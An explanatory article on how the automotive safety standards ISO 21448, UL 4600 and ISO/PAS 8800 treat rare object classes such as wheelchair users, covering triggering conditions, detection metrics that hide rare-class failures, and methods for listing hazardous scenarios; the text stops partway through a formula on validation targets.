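# How ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 treat rare object classes and triggering conditions

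## The three standards and the terms they use for rare hazards

ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are safety standards for road vehicles that use sensors and software to steer, brake or drive. Many of these vehicles use a neural network, trained on labelled examples, to detect pedestrians, cars and signs in the sensor data. The network usually performs best on the kinds of objects that appear most often in those examples. Driving footage contains many cars but very few wheelchair users, donkeys or firefighters on foot. A kind of object that appears in very few frames is a rare object class.

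A detector can miss such an object even when nothing is broken. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronics, deals with malfunctions such as failed hardware and software faults. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) opens by explaining that a vehicle that depends on sensing its surroundings can behave dangerously without having any fault that ISO 26262 covers. The first cause it lists is "the inability of the function to correctly perceive the environment", and it adds that such causes matter especially for machine learning.

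### Publishers, scope and editions

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published ISO 21448 in June 2022 under the title *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. Safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a specification or limits of technical capability. According to ISO's catalogue entry, the standard applies where safety depends on awareness of the situation and complex sensors and algorithms supply that awareness. This includes emergency braking and driving automation from Level 1, where the system helps with either steering or speed, to Level 5, where it drives everywhere without help. The standard replaced a provisional 2019 text with the same title, which ISO has withdrawn. The 2022 version widened the scope to all levels of automation and added a clause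 on the period after customers start using the function.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which is a lighter document than a full International Standard. ISO describes the 172-page document as covering AI elements in series-production vehicles, chiefly those built with machine learning. It tailors or extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for these elements, but overlaps only partly with ISO 21448. For example, ISO says that an engine control unit that uses AI to tune its own performance falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448, because it does not perceive the road. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover hazard analysis. Someone working at vehicle level under the older standards must establish that failing to detect a wheelchair user is dangerous before the AI team can derive a requirement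 from it.

UL 4600, from the American publisher UL Standards & Engagement, has a different subject, a vehicle's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reported the first edition, which came out as an American National Standard on April 1, 2020. "We're not standardizing the product," said Phil Koopman, then chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, the company that worked on the standard with UL. *Toward a Harmonized Approach*, a 2025 paper on structuring safety cases, quotes clause 1.2.3 of UL 4600 as offering "assessment criteria to determine the acceptability of a safety case" and treats the standard as support for arguments built from explicit claims.

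The second edition of UL 4600 appeared on March 15, 2022. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists revised requirements for the safety case, hazards, sensors and object tracking among the edition's changes. The third edition replaced it on March 17, 2023, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) presents the addition of trucks as the main change.

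The third edition of UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive with no human supervision. A Level 2 motorway assistant therefore falls under ISO 21448, and UL 4600 does not cover how effectively the driver supervises it. UL (2023) includes unusual scenes in its scope, such as a vehicle sent to park in a field with scattered cows and hay bales, or a fire where responders, victims and onlookers move among hoses and burning debris without regard to normal road use. A developer may exclude either scene from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is specified to work, but must then argue that the exclusion is safe.

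As of December 2026 these are still the current editions, and committees are working on all three. ISO's catalogue marks ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as "to be revised". The ISO 21448 revision began on October 14, 2025, according to DIN's *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards institute. ISO is replacing ISO/PAS 8800, a single specification, with a series of full International Standards. It registered two parts on October 7, 2026: ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to add detailed requirements for particular methods such as machine learning.

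Work on two ISO technical reports, which provide information but set no requirements, began on June 2, 2026. DIN lists them as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*. The first may matter more for rare classes than its status suggests, because the choice of metrics determines whether a rare class shows up at all.

The UL 4600 committee has also been adding material. Its agenda for April 2025 included further "prompt elements", the items that UL 4600 lists for a safety case to consider, according to a US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Product Safety Letter lists a proposal of February 27, 2026 on an "open autonomy safety case". The name matches a template in Wagner and Carlan's *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (2024), published to help companies build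 a safety case under UL 4600. In April 2026, the committee considered comments on an annex with an example safety case, according to CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### From a missed object to harm

ISO 21448 defines the terms for perception failures that occur without a fault. For example, a driverless taxi might be approaching a pedestrian crossing at dusk when a person in a wheelchair sets out from behind a parked van.

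The chain starts with a triggering condition, which ISO 21448 defines in entry 3.30 as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In this example, it is the low outline of a seated person in poor light, with the van hiding part of the wheelchair. The standard allows for several conditions that build up gradually, so the combination may be dangerous even if the wheelchair alone is harmless. It calls the combination a *potential* triggering condition until engineers have established that it sets off the reaction. Most entries on a developer's first list of rare objects have that status.

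The triggering condition activates a functional insufficiency. In the taxi example, this is the camera detector's poor detection of seated people, perhaps because its training images included few of them. The weakness is always present but has no effect until a triggering scene occurs. The detector then sends the rest of the system an object list that omits the person on the crossing. This omission is an output insufficiency, which is an inadequate output from one element after a triggering condition has activated its weakness.

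If the planner relies on the camera alone, the weakness leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and ISO calls it a single-point functional insufficiency. If a lidar (a laser scanner) also looks for obstacles, harm requires a weakness in the lidar too, and the ISO term is multiple-point functional insufficiency. The distinction matters for rare objects because two sensors can miss the same odd object for different reasons. A detector's miss rate on wheelchair users therefore does not give the vehicle's, in either direction, unless someone has measured how often the sensors fail together.

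The taxi holds its speed because no person is on its list. ISO calls this the hazardous behaviour and defines it at the level of the whole vehicle. It creates a hazard, which is a potential source of harm. For harm to occur, there must also be a scene in which the hazard can hurt someone, here the occupied crossing, and a failure to control the event. The taxi has no driver, so only the person in the wheelchair might still avoid the collision. In a Level 2 car, the driver should brake. Falling asleep at the wheel is indirect misuse, which makes the outcome worse. It is not a triggering condition, because it did not cause the detector to miss anyone.

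False detections can lead to hazards in the same way. ISO gives the example of an automated emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The insufficiency in this case may be low perception accuracy or a misclassification by the algorithm.

The chain makes a developer reason from a particular condition to a particular consequence, which is an advantage over dataset averages. A detector's score over a test set can serve as evidence for one link, the output insufficiency, but it does not identify the condition that caused the misses or the vehicle's response to them. The advantage depends on somebody having already identified the wheelchair, the dusk and the van.

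### Absent from the specification, or specified and missed

A rare object can enter the chain in two ways, which ISO defines separately. The first is an insufficiency of specification (entry 3.12). ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that is missing from the specification, "and thus the system cannot process it appropriately". The second is a performance insufficiency (entry 3.22), a limit of technical capability such as a sensor's short range or too little computing power. This category includes a sign that is in the specification but that the detector rarely recognises.

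The two cases require different evidence. If a class is specified but poorly detected, testers can reveal the weakness by collecting enough examples and scoring that class separately. If the class is absent from the specification, it may well be absent from the labelling instructions too. The test set then has no label for it, and the per-class scores look complete even though the class is missing. More test driving with the same labels would not help much. Someone has to notice the omission, and methods for doing so are part of the search for triggering conditions.

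In ISO 21448, "specification" is a broad term that includes requirements engineers derive from the specification or from safety analyses, even if a company files them under another name. On this reading, a detector's list of classes can have an insufficiency of specification, just as a vehicle's feature description can. ISO/PAS 8800 has a related concept for AI systems, the input space, which is the range of situations and data formats that the system must handle. It includes a subclause on refining the definition of the input space.

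The same missed detection can fall under either route, depending on how the specification is read. Suppose a specification requires detection of "animals" and the training images show dogs and deer. Missing a donkey is a performance insufficiency if "animals" clearly includes donkeys, but a specification gap if the term was too vague for developers to know they should collect donkey images. According to ISO, either kind of insufficiency can be known or unknown at a given time, so a classification made during development may need to change after an incident.

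### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, based on whether the developers know of the scenario and whether the system behaves hazardously in it. A scenario here is a sequence of scenes over time, along with the actions and events that shape it. The taxi's scenarios might divide as follows.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The wheelchair user at dusk behind a van, once tests have shown that the taxi fails to brake | The same crossing in daylight, where the taxi stops in every test |
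| **Unknown** | A firefighter backing across the road with a hose, which nobody has listed and the detector misses | A donkey on a lane, which nobody has listed but for which the taxi would stop |

ISO 21448 aims to reduce hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Clause 10 covers known scenarios and includes an evaluation of the residual risk from the hazardous ones, which is the risk that remains after all measures. Clause 11 does the same for unknown scenarios. Ideally, a test drive or a field report first turns an unknown hazard from a rare object into a known one. A change to the system, followed by testing, or a restriction on where the vehicle may drive can then make the scenario no longer hazardous.

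A rare scenario is not necessarily unknown. Developers know that wheelchair users exist, even if few appear in the data, so scenarios in which they cross the road are mostly known and can be tested deliberately. An unlisted scenario may even be common, if the developers come from a country where the object involved never appears on the road. A scenario's area also depends on the system as built. A new detector can make a safe scenario hazardous, and a team that does not repeat its tests will leave that scenario in the wrong area.

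### Detection metrics and the wheelchair calculation

Testers score a detector by comparing its output with labels on the same frames. A true positive is an existing object that the detector perceives. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes false negatives as objects that the system misses and false positives as wrongly detected "ghost objects". For camera images, testers usually count a detection as correct when its box overlaps the labelled box enough, often when the shared area is at least half the area the two boxes cover together.

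Two ratios follow. With TP, FP and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives,

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, so missing pedestrians lowers it. The false negative rate is 1 minus recall. Precision is the share of detections that are real, so it falls when false detections make a car brake for road signs.

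A detector assigns a confidence score to each detection, and engineers set the minimum score, or threshold, at which the vehicle acts. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more objects but usually produces more false detections. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off for one class. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies, so a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the unweighted mean of the AP values over all classes. Some benchmarks also average over several overlap requirements. Overall recall and mAP are both forms of aggregate accuracy, meaning any score averaged over a whole dataset or over all classes.

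Now take a test set of one million labelled objects in which 0.05%, or 500, are wheelchair users. If the detector finds 99% of every class, it finds 990,000 objects and misses five wheelchair users. Let recall on wheelchair users fall to 50% and leave everything else alone. The detector now misses 250 of them, fifty times as many. Overall recall changes by

0.0005 × (0.99 − 0.50) = 0.000245

or about 0.025 percentage points, from 99% to roughly 98.98%. A dashboard that rounds to one decimal place shows 99.0% both times.

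Even reporting recall to more decimal places might not reveal that a detector misses half the wheelchair users. If each detection is treated as an independent trial, a recall near 99% on a test set of 100,000 objects has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. Missing half the wheelchair users would lower recall by less than that.

Mean average precision (mAP) partly avoids this problem because it gives each class the same weight, however few objects the class contains. If wheelchair users are one of ten classes and their AP falls from 0.90 to 0.45, mAP drops by 0.045, which an engineer would notice. But gains of 0.05 in each of the other nine classes would cancel the drop. Equal weighting also doesn't help when the labels put wheelchair users under "pedestrian". If pedestrians make up a fifth of all objects, wheelchair users are 0.25% of that class, and the same failure lowers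 pedestrian recall by only about 0.12 percentage points. A requirement to report results "by class" therefore exposes a rare group only if that group has its own class.

### How far each text binds

All three documents are voluntary and bind a company only when it claims conformity or when a customer, contract or regulator requires it. Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. An informative annex explains or illustrates and adds no requirements.

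Much of the practical advice on rare objects is informative rather than normative. All four annexes of ISO 21448 are informative, including Annex B on scenario and system analyses and Annex C on verification and validation. The standard's specific treatment of machine learning is also informative, since ISO's explanation of what ISO/PAS 8800 builds on places it in Annex D.2. A company can therefore use methods other than those in the annexes to meet the requirements in the main clauses, which cover finding potential triggering conditions and evaluating known and unknown scenarios.

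In ISO/PAS 8800, Clause 5 sets the requirements for conformity, and Clauses 7 to 15 each have a subclause of general requirements, on subjects including datasets, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation. The introduction says that the document cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk, because the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. ISO/PAS 8800 instead concentrates on principles that each project uses to write its own assurance argument. It does not, for example, set a minimum recall for detecting wheelchair users. Annex H covers typical performance metrics for machine learning, but it is informative and sets no requirements.

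A PAS differs from an International Standard more in how settled its text is than in how strict its "shall" clauses are. ISO uses the format to meet market demand for quick guidance and can approve a PAS by agreement among a working group's experts, a lower bar than the wider vote an International Standard requires. ISO must convert or withdraw a PAS within six years. ISO 21448 was published as a PAS in January 2019 and became a full standard in June 2022, and the 8800 series has now started the same process.

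Each clause of UL 4600 states something that the safety case has to establish, then lists items to consider, called prompt elements, in four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. The grade determines how freely a developer may depart from the item. For example, clause 8.4.1 covers whether perception performs acceptably. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, which used the version put to the vote before publication, evidence for that claim must include at least false negative and false positive rates and can include "other relevant metrics". That wording, taken alone, would allow a false negative rate calculated over all objects, which would hide failures to detect wheelchair users just as overall recall does.

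UL 4600 requires a developer to consider all the prompt elements in its lists and to argue that the risk is acceptable despite them. Excluding a hazard from the ODD does not remove this duty. In the standard's example, a vehicle whose ODD excludes snow still needs an argument about unforecast snow that arrives mid-trip. The developer might show that the vehicle can stop safely in its lane, and produce evidence that snow is rare enough in that place for occasional stops to be acceptable. By the same reasoning, a company that excludes donkeys has to explain what its vehicle does when one wanders onto the road. UL 4600 also describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects design teams to extend them for their own vehicle and domain. This expectation addresses classes that are absent from a specification, but it depends on the team to think of them.

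UL 4600 leaves the meaning of "acceptable" largely to whoever writes the safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a vehicle is "safe" under the standard when its risk after mitigation is acceptable as the safety case defines it, and that acceptability concerns the vehicle's overall risk, not each risk separately. Prompt element 6.1.1.3.a, which is highly recommended, accordingly proposes summing the risks. A sum, like an average, can hide a grave risk to a small group. If wheelchair users are a tiny share of the people a taxi meets, a grave risk to each of them adds little to the total, and a safety case can satisfy this element without stating the risk to them.

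## Listing rare objects and triggering conditions before testing

A developer can stage a test with a wheelchair user at dusk only after someone has written that scene down. All three standards include a step for listing such scenes, but the sources differ. Under ISO 21448, engineers derive the scenes from their own system and the places where it will drive. UL 4600 lists many of them itself. ISO/PAS 8800 starts from a definition of the inputs that an AI component has to handle.

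### What each standard requires

Clause 7 of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers potential functional insufficiencies and the conditions that might activate them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes the clause as a duty to identify conditions, such as a particular layout of the surroundings, that expose gaps in a system and lead to hazardous events. A developer therefore has to list these conditions and, under Subclause 7.4, judge whether the system's response to them is acceptable.

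The withdrawn 2019 version of the standard required developers to identify "triggering events", as ISO then called them, but it did not require a systematic method, for which it used only the word "can". It suggested that engineers work both from a component's known limits, to find scenarios in which those limits matter, and from the environment, to find which limits it would expose.

The 2019 text's sensor categories were nearly all physical, such as weather, glare, interference and range. Its algorithm categories included road infrastructure, the behaviour of other road users and "algorithm limitation". An engineer working through these headings would soon list low sun, but there was no heading for a kind of person who rarely appears in the training images. The 2022 edition has subclauses for planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and misuse, but still has no separate one for perception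 algorithms.

Under the 2019 text, a response was acceptable if the probability of a hazardous event stayed below the validation target and no scenario was systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. ISO explained that an event could be very unlikely across a fleet and still be unacceptable if a specific vehicle behaviour made it probable. Its example was a structure that always makes an emergency braking system brake too hard. By that reasoning, a taxi that regularly fails to detect wheelchair users is unacceptable even if it meets so few of them that the fleet-wide probability of a hazardous event stays below the target.

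The informative Annex B of ISO's 2021 draft covers deriving misuse scenarios, constructing scenario factors, adapting established safety analyses, and applying system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, describe the list of scenario factors as a non-exhaustive starting point. They add that ISO recommends exploratory methods such as STPA where engineers do not sufficiently understand how the system interacts with its surroundings. In their view, the standard still lacks a concrete method for finding conditions missing from the list.

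UL 4600 also leaves the method open. It requires a hazard log but accepts any reasonable approach to identifying the hazards. Much of its guidance on what to list comes instead from the prompt elements. Environmental examples in Mobility Engineering include lightning that strikes a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road. For road users, Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in slides for Edge Case Research, name pedestrians, "light mobility" and emergency responders. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* adds bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles.

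The term "emergency responders" may prompt a team to think of a firefighter backing across the road with a hose. "Light mobility" may make some readers think of wheelchairs, and others only of scooters and bicycles. According to UL, the scope of UL 4600 also includes the effects of incomplete or biased training data, and changes in the types of object on the road during a vehicle's life. Because of such changes, a list that was adequate at launch may need new entries later.

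ISO/PAS 8800 divides the task between Clause 9, which includes the definition of the input space, and Clause 13, which covers the safety analysis of the AI system. For example, if the vehicle-level team sets a requirement to detect people on crossings, the AI team has to state which postures, mobility aids, lighting conditions and image formats the requirement covers, and analyse how the detector could fail on them. If the input space mentions only people on foot, a safety analysis limited to that input space will miss wheelchair users.

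ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe a method, although Hodge and colleagues interpret it as requiring synthetic edge-case scenarios to find gaps in the data and the model. An edge case here is a rare scenario at the boundary of the ODD. Even under their interpretation, the developer chooses which edge cases to create.

None of the three standards gives a number for when the list is complete. The 2019 text came closest, with an example in which the validation target is to cover every known and relevant triggering event on a list. A team can reach 100% on that target even if the list omits a rare object, such as a donkey. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* has an annex with accident data and results on how well its traffic scenarios cover cyclists and pedestrians. Accident records help because they are an independent source of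 entries, but they mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers, who rarely fail to recognise someone in a wheelchair as a person.

### Working forward from the limits of sensors and algorithms

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) starts from what a function and its parts can do. Its example is the automatic emergency brake on SPIDER, a mobile test robot that drives without a human backup. Four lidars, one at each corner, provide data for a grid that shows which patches of ground are occupied. The robot brakes when an object comes within a minimum distance.

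The engineers first describe the function and fix an ideal setting, here a dry one-way road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. The minimum distance follows from a published formula for safe following, which for a stationary object becomes

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b)

where v is the robot's speed, ρ its response time, a the acceleration it might still apply during that time, and b its braking. At 50 km/h, with a response time of one second, an acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 5 m/s², d comes to about 40 metres.

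Next, the engineers take conditions from a database they built from two taxonomies, one in an ISO 21448 annex and one from BSI, the British standards body. The database runs from broad headings such as environmental conditions down to graded entries such as heavy snow. The engineers add one condition at a time to the ideal setting so they can tell which one caused a problem. They discuss with developers and domain experts whether each condition would push raw sensing, perception software, decision or actuation past its limit.

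The published extract from their analysis has three entries. Heavy snow, with visibility below 500 metres and more than 5 mm of precipitation an hour, may shorten the lidar's range so much that the robot detects the object too late to stop. Fog with visibility below 200 metres may cause false detections and needless braking. Rain above 7.6 mm an hour may wet the road enough that the robot needs more than the calculated distance to stop. The severity and exposure ratings in the entries are expert judgements, not measurements.

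Thresholds like these make a condition testable, and the calculation ties each condition to a consequence. The approach is weaker on unfamiliar objects because every entry starts from a known limit. SPIDER largely avoids this problem because it brakes for anything that fills a cell of its grid, whatever the object is. A camera detector with a fixed list of classes lacks this protection, so its engineers have to know which kinds of object it handles badly before they can apply the approach to them.

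### Building an ontology and combining its elements

An ontology is a structured list of the kinds of thing in a domain, with their properties and the relations between them. Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, built one ontology for things in the road scene and another for the stages of perception. The scene ontology distinguishes between objects the vehicle must respond to, such as pedestrians, disturbances it should ignore, such as leaves, and light and weather. Each object has properties that affect how sensors detect it, including material, colour, shape and accessories. The ontology also includes relations between things, such as whether one can hide, cover, illuminate, carry or resemble another.

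The engineer then pairs each property with each stage of perception and assumes the property's worst plausible value. For a lidar detecting a movable obstacle, the worst surface material reflects very little laser light, which weakens the returning signal. One resulting candidate condition is a carton of low-reflectivity material on the road. The engineer also considers distance, which usually makes a condition worse. Finally, the engineer ranks the candidates qualitatively by giving each candidate one of four grades for probability and one of four for criticality.

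Xing and colleagues applied the method to a Level 3 road sweeper for campuses and parks. Its one front camera recognised pedestrians and cyclists, and its two lidars detected obstacles and kerbs. The system did not combine camera and lidar data. The team generated 87 triggering conditions from seven elements (pedestrians, movable obstacles, roadside structures, leaves, litter, illumination and rain) and tested 20 of them with real objects on a campus road.

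Fifteen of the 20 changed the sweeper's behaviour in ways the team did not intend. Two led to near collisions in which the safety driver intervened, one of them after water droplets covered the lidar. In six, a wrong classification led to risky behaviour around pedestrians. In several of these cases, the lidar registered the person as a static obstacle, so the sweeper steered around them when it should have stopped and waited. Another five delayed the sweeper's braking for a pedestrian, and two had no hazardous effect.

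The method finds real weaknesses, including some that a count of missed objects would overlook, because the sweeper often did detect that something was there. The team tested only 20 of the 87 conditions, chosen as typical cases, so the results don't show that three quarters of all 87 are real. Individual results also look noisy. A pedestrian whose legs were behind traffic barrels caused risky behaviour, but the same arrangement caused only hesitation when the pedestrian's clothes matched the colour of the barrels, which should have been harder.

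In *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich with a supervisor from Mercedes-Benz, Wan (2025) concluded that no mature method yet exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. ISO 21448 had made this analysis part of a full standard more than three years earlier. Wan's ontology links scenarios, functional insufficiencies and hazardous manoeuvres, and a software tool uses it to generate triggering conditions automatically.

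Automating the combination of elements saves work and makes an engineer less likely to forget a combination, but people still choose the elements. Xing and colleagues chose their seven, and a sweeper team that left out animals would generate no conditions involving animals.

### Testing an expert model against recorded drives

Adee and colleagues, most of them at the supplier Bosch, use recorded data to show experts where their list falls short. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. Two experts drew the first version for a lidar detector. In it, weather affects the road surface and the illumination, which both affect reflection. Reflection, occlusion and truncation (an object partly outside the view) affect whether the detector misses an object.

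The data then fill in the tables. For an outcome x, such as a miss, under a combination of causes u, the estimated probability is

θ(x | u) = M(u, x) / M(u)

where M(u) is the number of training examples with those causes and M(u, x) is the number of those that also had the outcome. If 100 largely hidden objects appear in the training data and the detector missed 30 of them, the model gives a miss a probability of 0.30 for such objects.

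The team kept back a random 20% of the data. For each object in it, they looked up the probability the model gave the actual outcome, and calculated what share of the training examples had outcomes at least as improbable. A share below 5% marks the object as surprising. A scene counts as relevant when more than 5% of its objects are surprising, with a fractional count for ties. Experts look at each relevant scene and either name a condition that the model lacks or attribute the scene to chance. They add the new condition to the network, recalculate the tables and count the relevant scenes again, taking a lower count as support for the condition.

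On average, the procedure selected 3.68% of the test scenes for the experts to inspect. In the round with the most relevant scenes for missed detections, they saw a possible new triggering condition in 33 of 62 scenes. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, cars on a trailer five times and construction twice. Eight mentions were of errors in the human labels, which are faults in the reference data rather than road conditions. The team then tried several changes to the network.

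| Change to the model | Outcome tested | Change in relevant scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add traffic density | Missed detection | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Add traffic density | Reflection | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Add highway or urban context | Missed detection | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Add vehicle activity (parked, moving and so on) | Missed detection | +29.02% | Rejected |
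| Remove truncation | Missed detection | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The rejection of vehicle activity is as informative as the acceptance of traffic density, because a method that relied only on expert opinion would have kept vehicle activity, which the experts had named in 11 scenes. The experts thought that context might well matter, but the result was inconclusive because urban driving supplied only 863 of about 200,500 data points. Other rare conditions may also have too little data for a conclusion.

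The rule for choosing scenes can also dilute a rare failure, much as an average does. If a scene has one very surprising miss and the rest of its objects are ordinary, the miss makes up more than 5% of the objects only when there are fewer than 20. At a crowded junction, the same miss would not bring the scene to the experts' attention.

Adee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that the final network is complete. A team could set a limit on the number of relevant scenes and stop there, but an accepted condition may be only a proxy for a cause that nobody has identified. New conditions also need labels. The experts noticed cars on trailers, but the team could not test whether they mattered because the dataset had no label for them.

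### Generating scenarios with language models

Hodge and colleagues use a language model to write the first draft of the list. The model receives descriptions of the environment, the system and its requirements, and writes scenarios in batches of four as structured text. A different model criticises each scenario, the first model revises it, and a simulator runs the result. The program then requests similar scenarios if the system under test does badly, or scenarios unlike the recent ones if it does well. Afterwards, the researchers group the results and read the descriptions to work out which conditions caused the failures.

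The system under test was a simulated robot that visits numbered tiles in a round arena while avoiding obstacles. The program treated a scenario as worth pursuing if the robot's success score was 45 or lower, if it crashed more than 24 times, or if it reached fewer than 75% of the tiles on average. Everything ran on one laptop, and the method found more edge cases and hazards than baseline scenario generators.

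The loop needs no prior list of weaknesses, which is an advantage over working forward from known limits, but it can only test what its scenario format can describe. In this experiment, a scenario specified only the positions and sizes of obstacles and the arrangement of tiles, so it could not include a wheelchair. The researchers note that the format can also hold weather or moving objects, but someone has to add them. Small models also tend to repeat a few themes, so the program shows the model its recent scenarios and prompts it for something new.

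### The wheelchair user at dusk

In the earlier example, a driverless taxi's camera detector misses a person in a wheelchair as they come out from behind a parked van at dusk.

An engineer who works forward from the camera's limits quickly identifies dusk, because low light reduces contrast, and finds the van by asking what can block the view. The wheelchair is harder to identify because the engineer must know which body shapes are rare in the detector's training images, as well as understand the camera. Adding conditions one at a time can also miss a dangerous combination. The taxi might pass tests with a wheelchair user in daylight, a standing pedestrian at dusk and a standing pedestrian behind a van, but never be tested with a wheelchair user behind a van at dusk.

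The ontology handles combinations well. Xing and colleagues already included a pedestrian sitting by the road, for whom the sweeper hesitated, and strong low sun behind a pedestrian at nightfall, which led to risky behaviour. Their pedestrian also had accessories, including an umbrella and a skateboard. If someone adds "wheelchair" as an accessory, the method can combine it with dusk and a parked van. But five postures, six accessories, four kinds of light and five objects that can hide a pedestrian yield 600 combinations for a single class, so the team has to choose among them. A ranking that includes probability may put a wheelchair user at dusk behind a van near the bottom because that combination is rare. A high criticality grade can offset this if the grader recognises the danger.

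With the Bayesian network, nobody has to think of wheelchairs in advance, but the taxi fleet must have recorded someone in one, the annotators must have labelled that person, and the detector must have missed them. Even then, this scene might not stand out. If the network already includes poor light and occlusion, and the detector misses many people under those conditions, another miss is expected. A miss of the same person in full daylight, with nothing blocking the view, would be much more surprising. An expert who saw that scene would probably name the wheelchair as a triggering condition, and the team could then go back and examine the dusk cases.

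The three procedures therefore fail for different reasons, which is an argument for using more than one. If the system unexpectedly misses a wheelchair in daylight, analysts can add the missing word "wheelchair" to the ontology, then use the ontology to generate the dusk scene that would have looked ordinary statistically. The new entry belongs in the Clause 7 list under ISO 21448, the hazard log under UL 4600 and the input space under ISO/PAS 8800.

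### The dispute over long lists

A team can also use a ready-made list to identify rare objects such as the wheelchair. Phil Koopman, the main technical contributor to UL 4600, told Mobility Engineering that the standard collects all the "Did you think of that?" items. Each method above depends at some point on somebody's memory, and a list drawn up by dozens of people from different companies covers more than one team is likely to remember. UL (2019) released the voting draft for personal use, and its text is mostly identical to the first edition, so even a team that never claims conformity can check its own list against the prompts.

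Koopman reports hearing complaints that UL 4600 is "so thick" that developers fear a lot of new work. A more serious worry is that engineers may treat a long list as a box-ticking exercise, writing a sentence beside each prompt and looking no further once they reach the end. Some readers already see the standard as a checklist. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues describe it as a checklist of the elements necessary to ensure that a function is safe in all aspects, which considerably overstates what its lists are meant to do.

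Koopman answers the complaint about UL 4600's volume by saying that "you only have to do the stuff that matters". The unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), written by a principal contributor to the standard, also says that a safety case may leave out topics that do not apply to the vehicle. The requirement to argue that the risk is acceptable is a better reply to the complaint about box-ticking, because ticking "pedestrians" on a list does not meet that requirement.

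The strength of that reply depends on who reviews the argument. According to the same FAQ, the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts within the development team do the substantive technical assessment. The assessor should notice a prompt that has no argument behind it. But a well-documented argument about pedestrians that omits seated ones could pass review, especially if the technical reviewers have the same blind spot as its writers.

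The list is still worth having because it takes little effort and prevents the most avoidable omissions. The studies described here offer no evidence that engineers search less hard once they have a list, but none compared teams with and without one, so this remains possible. An assessor can check for it by looking in the hazard log for rare objects that UL 4600's prompts don't mention. If there are none, the team probably didn't search beyond the list.

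## Setting performance targets for a class or a condition

Once a developer has listed wheelchair users as an object class, the engineers must decide how often the detector may miss one, because no detector finds every object. Under ISO 21448, they start with the risk that the whole vehicle is allowed to pose and derive the detector's target from it, but the developer has to supply most of the steps and all of the numbers.

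### From tolerable risk to a limit on missed objects

Setting a target starts with the acceptance criterion, which ISO defines as a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, or a comparison. In ISO's example of a comparison, a lane-keeping system may mistakenly steer the car off course, but no further than a gust of side wind would.

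*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the rationales that ISO 21448 offers for choosing a criterion. A developer can show that the system is at least as good as a comparable one, that it prevents more harm than it causes (a positive risk balance), or that further risk reduction is not reasonably practicable. The developer can also compare the risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population. The standard allows other rationales, and Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* proposes one called "effectively no fleet incidents".

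According to *Aspects to consider while defining acceptance criteria and validation target* (2022), developers tend to choose the target from the average number of deaths or crashes per mile or per hour, and it is doubtful whether such values reflect acceptable risk. The target is therefore usually based on an average before any detector is tested.

A validation target turns the criterion into something that a test can show, such as no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a given length. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, explain the calculation in the standard's informative Annex C.2:

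R = A / (P_E × P_C × P_S)

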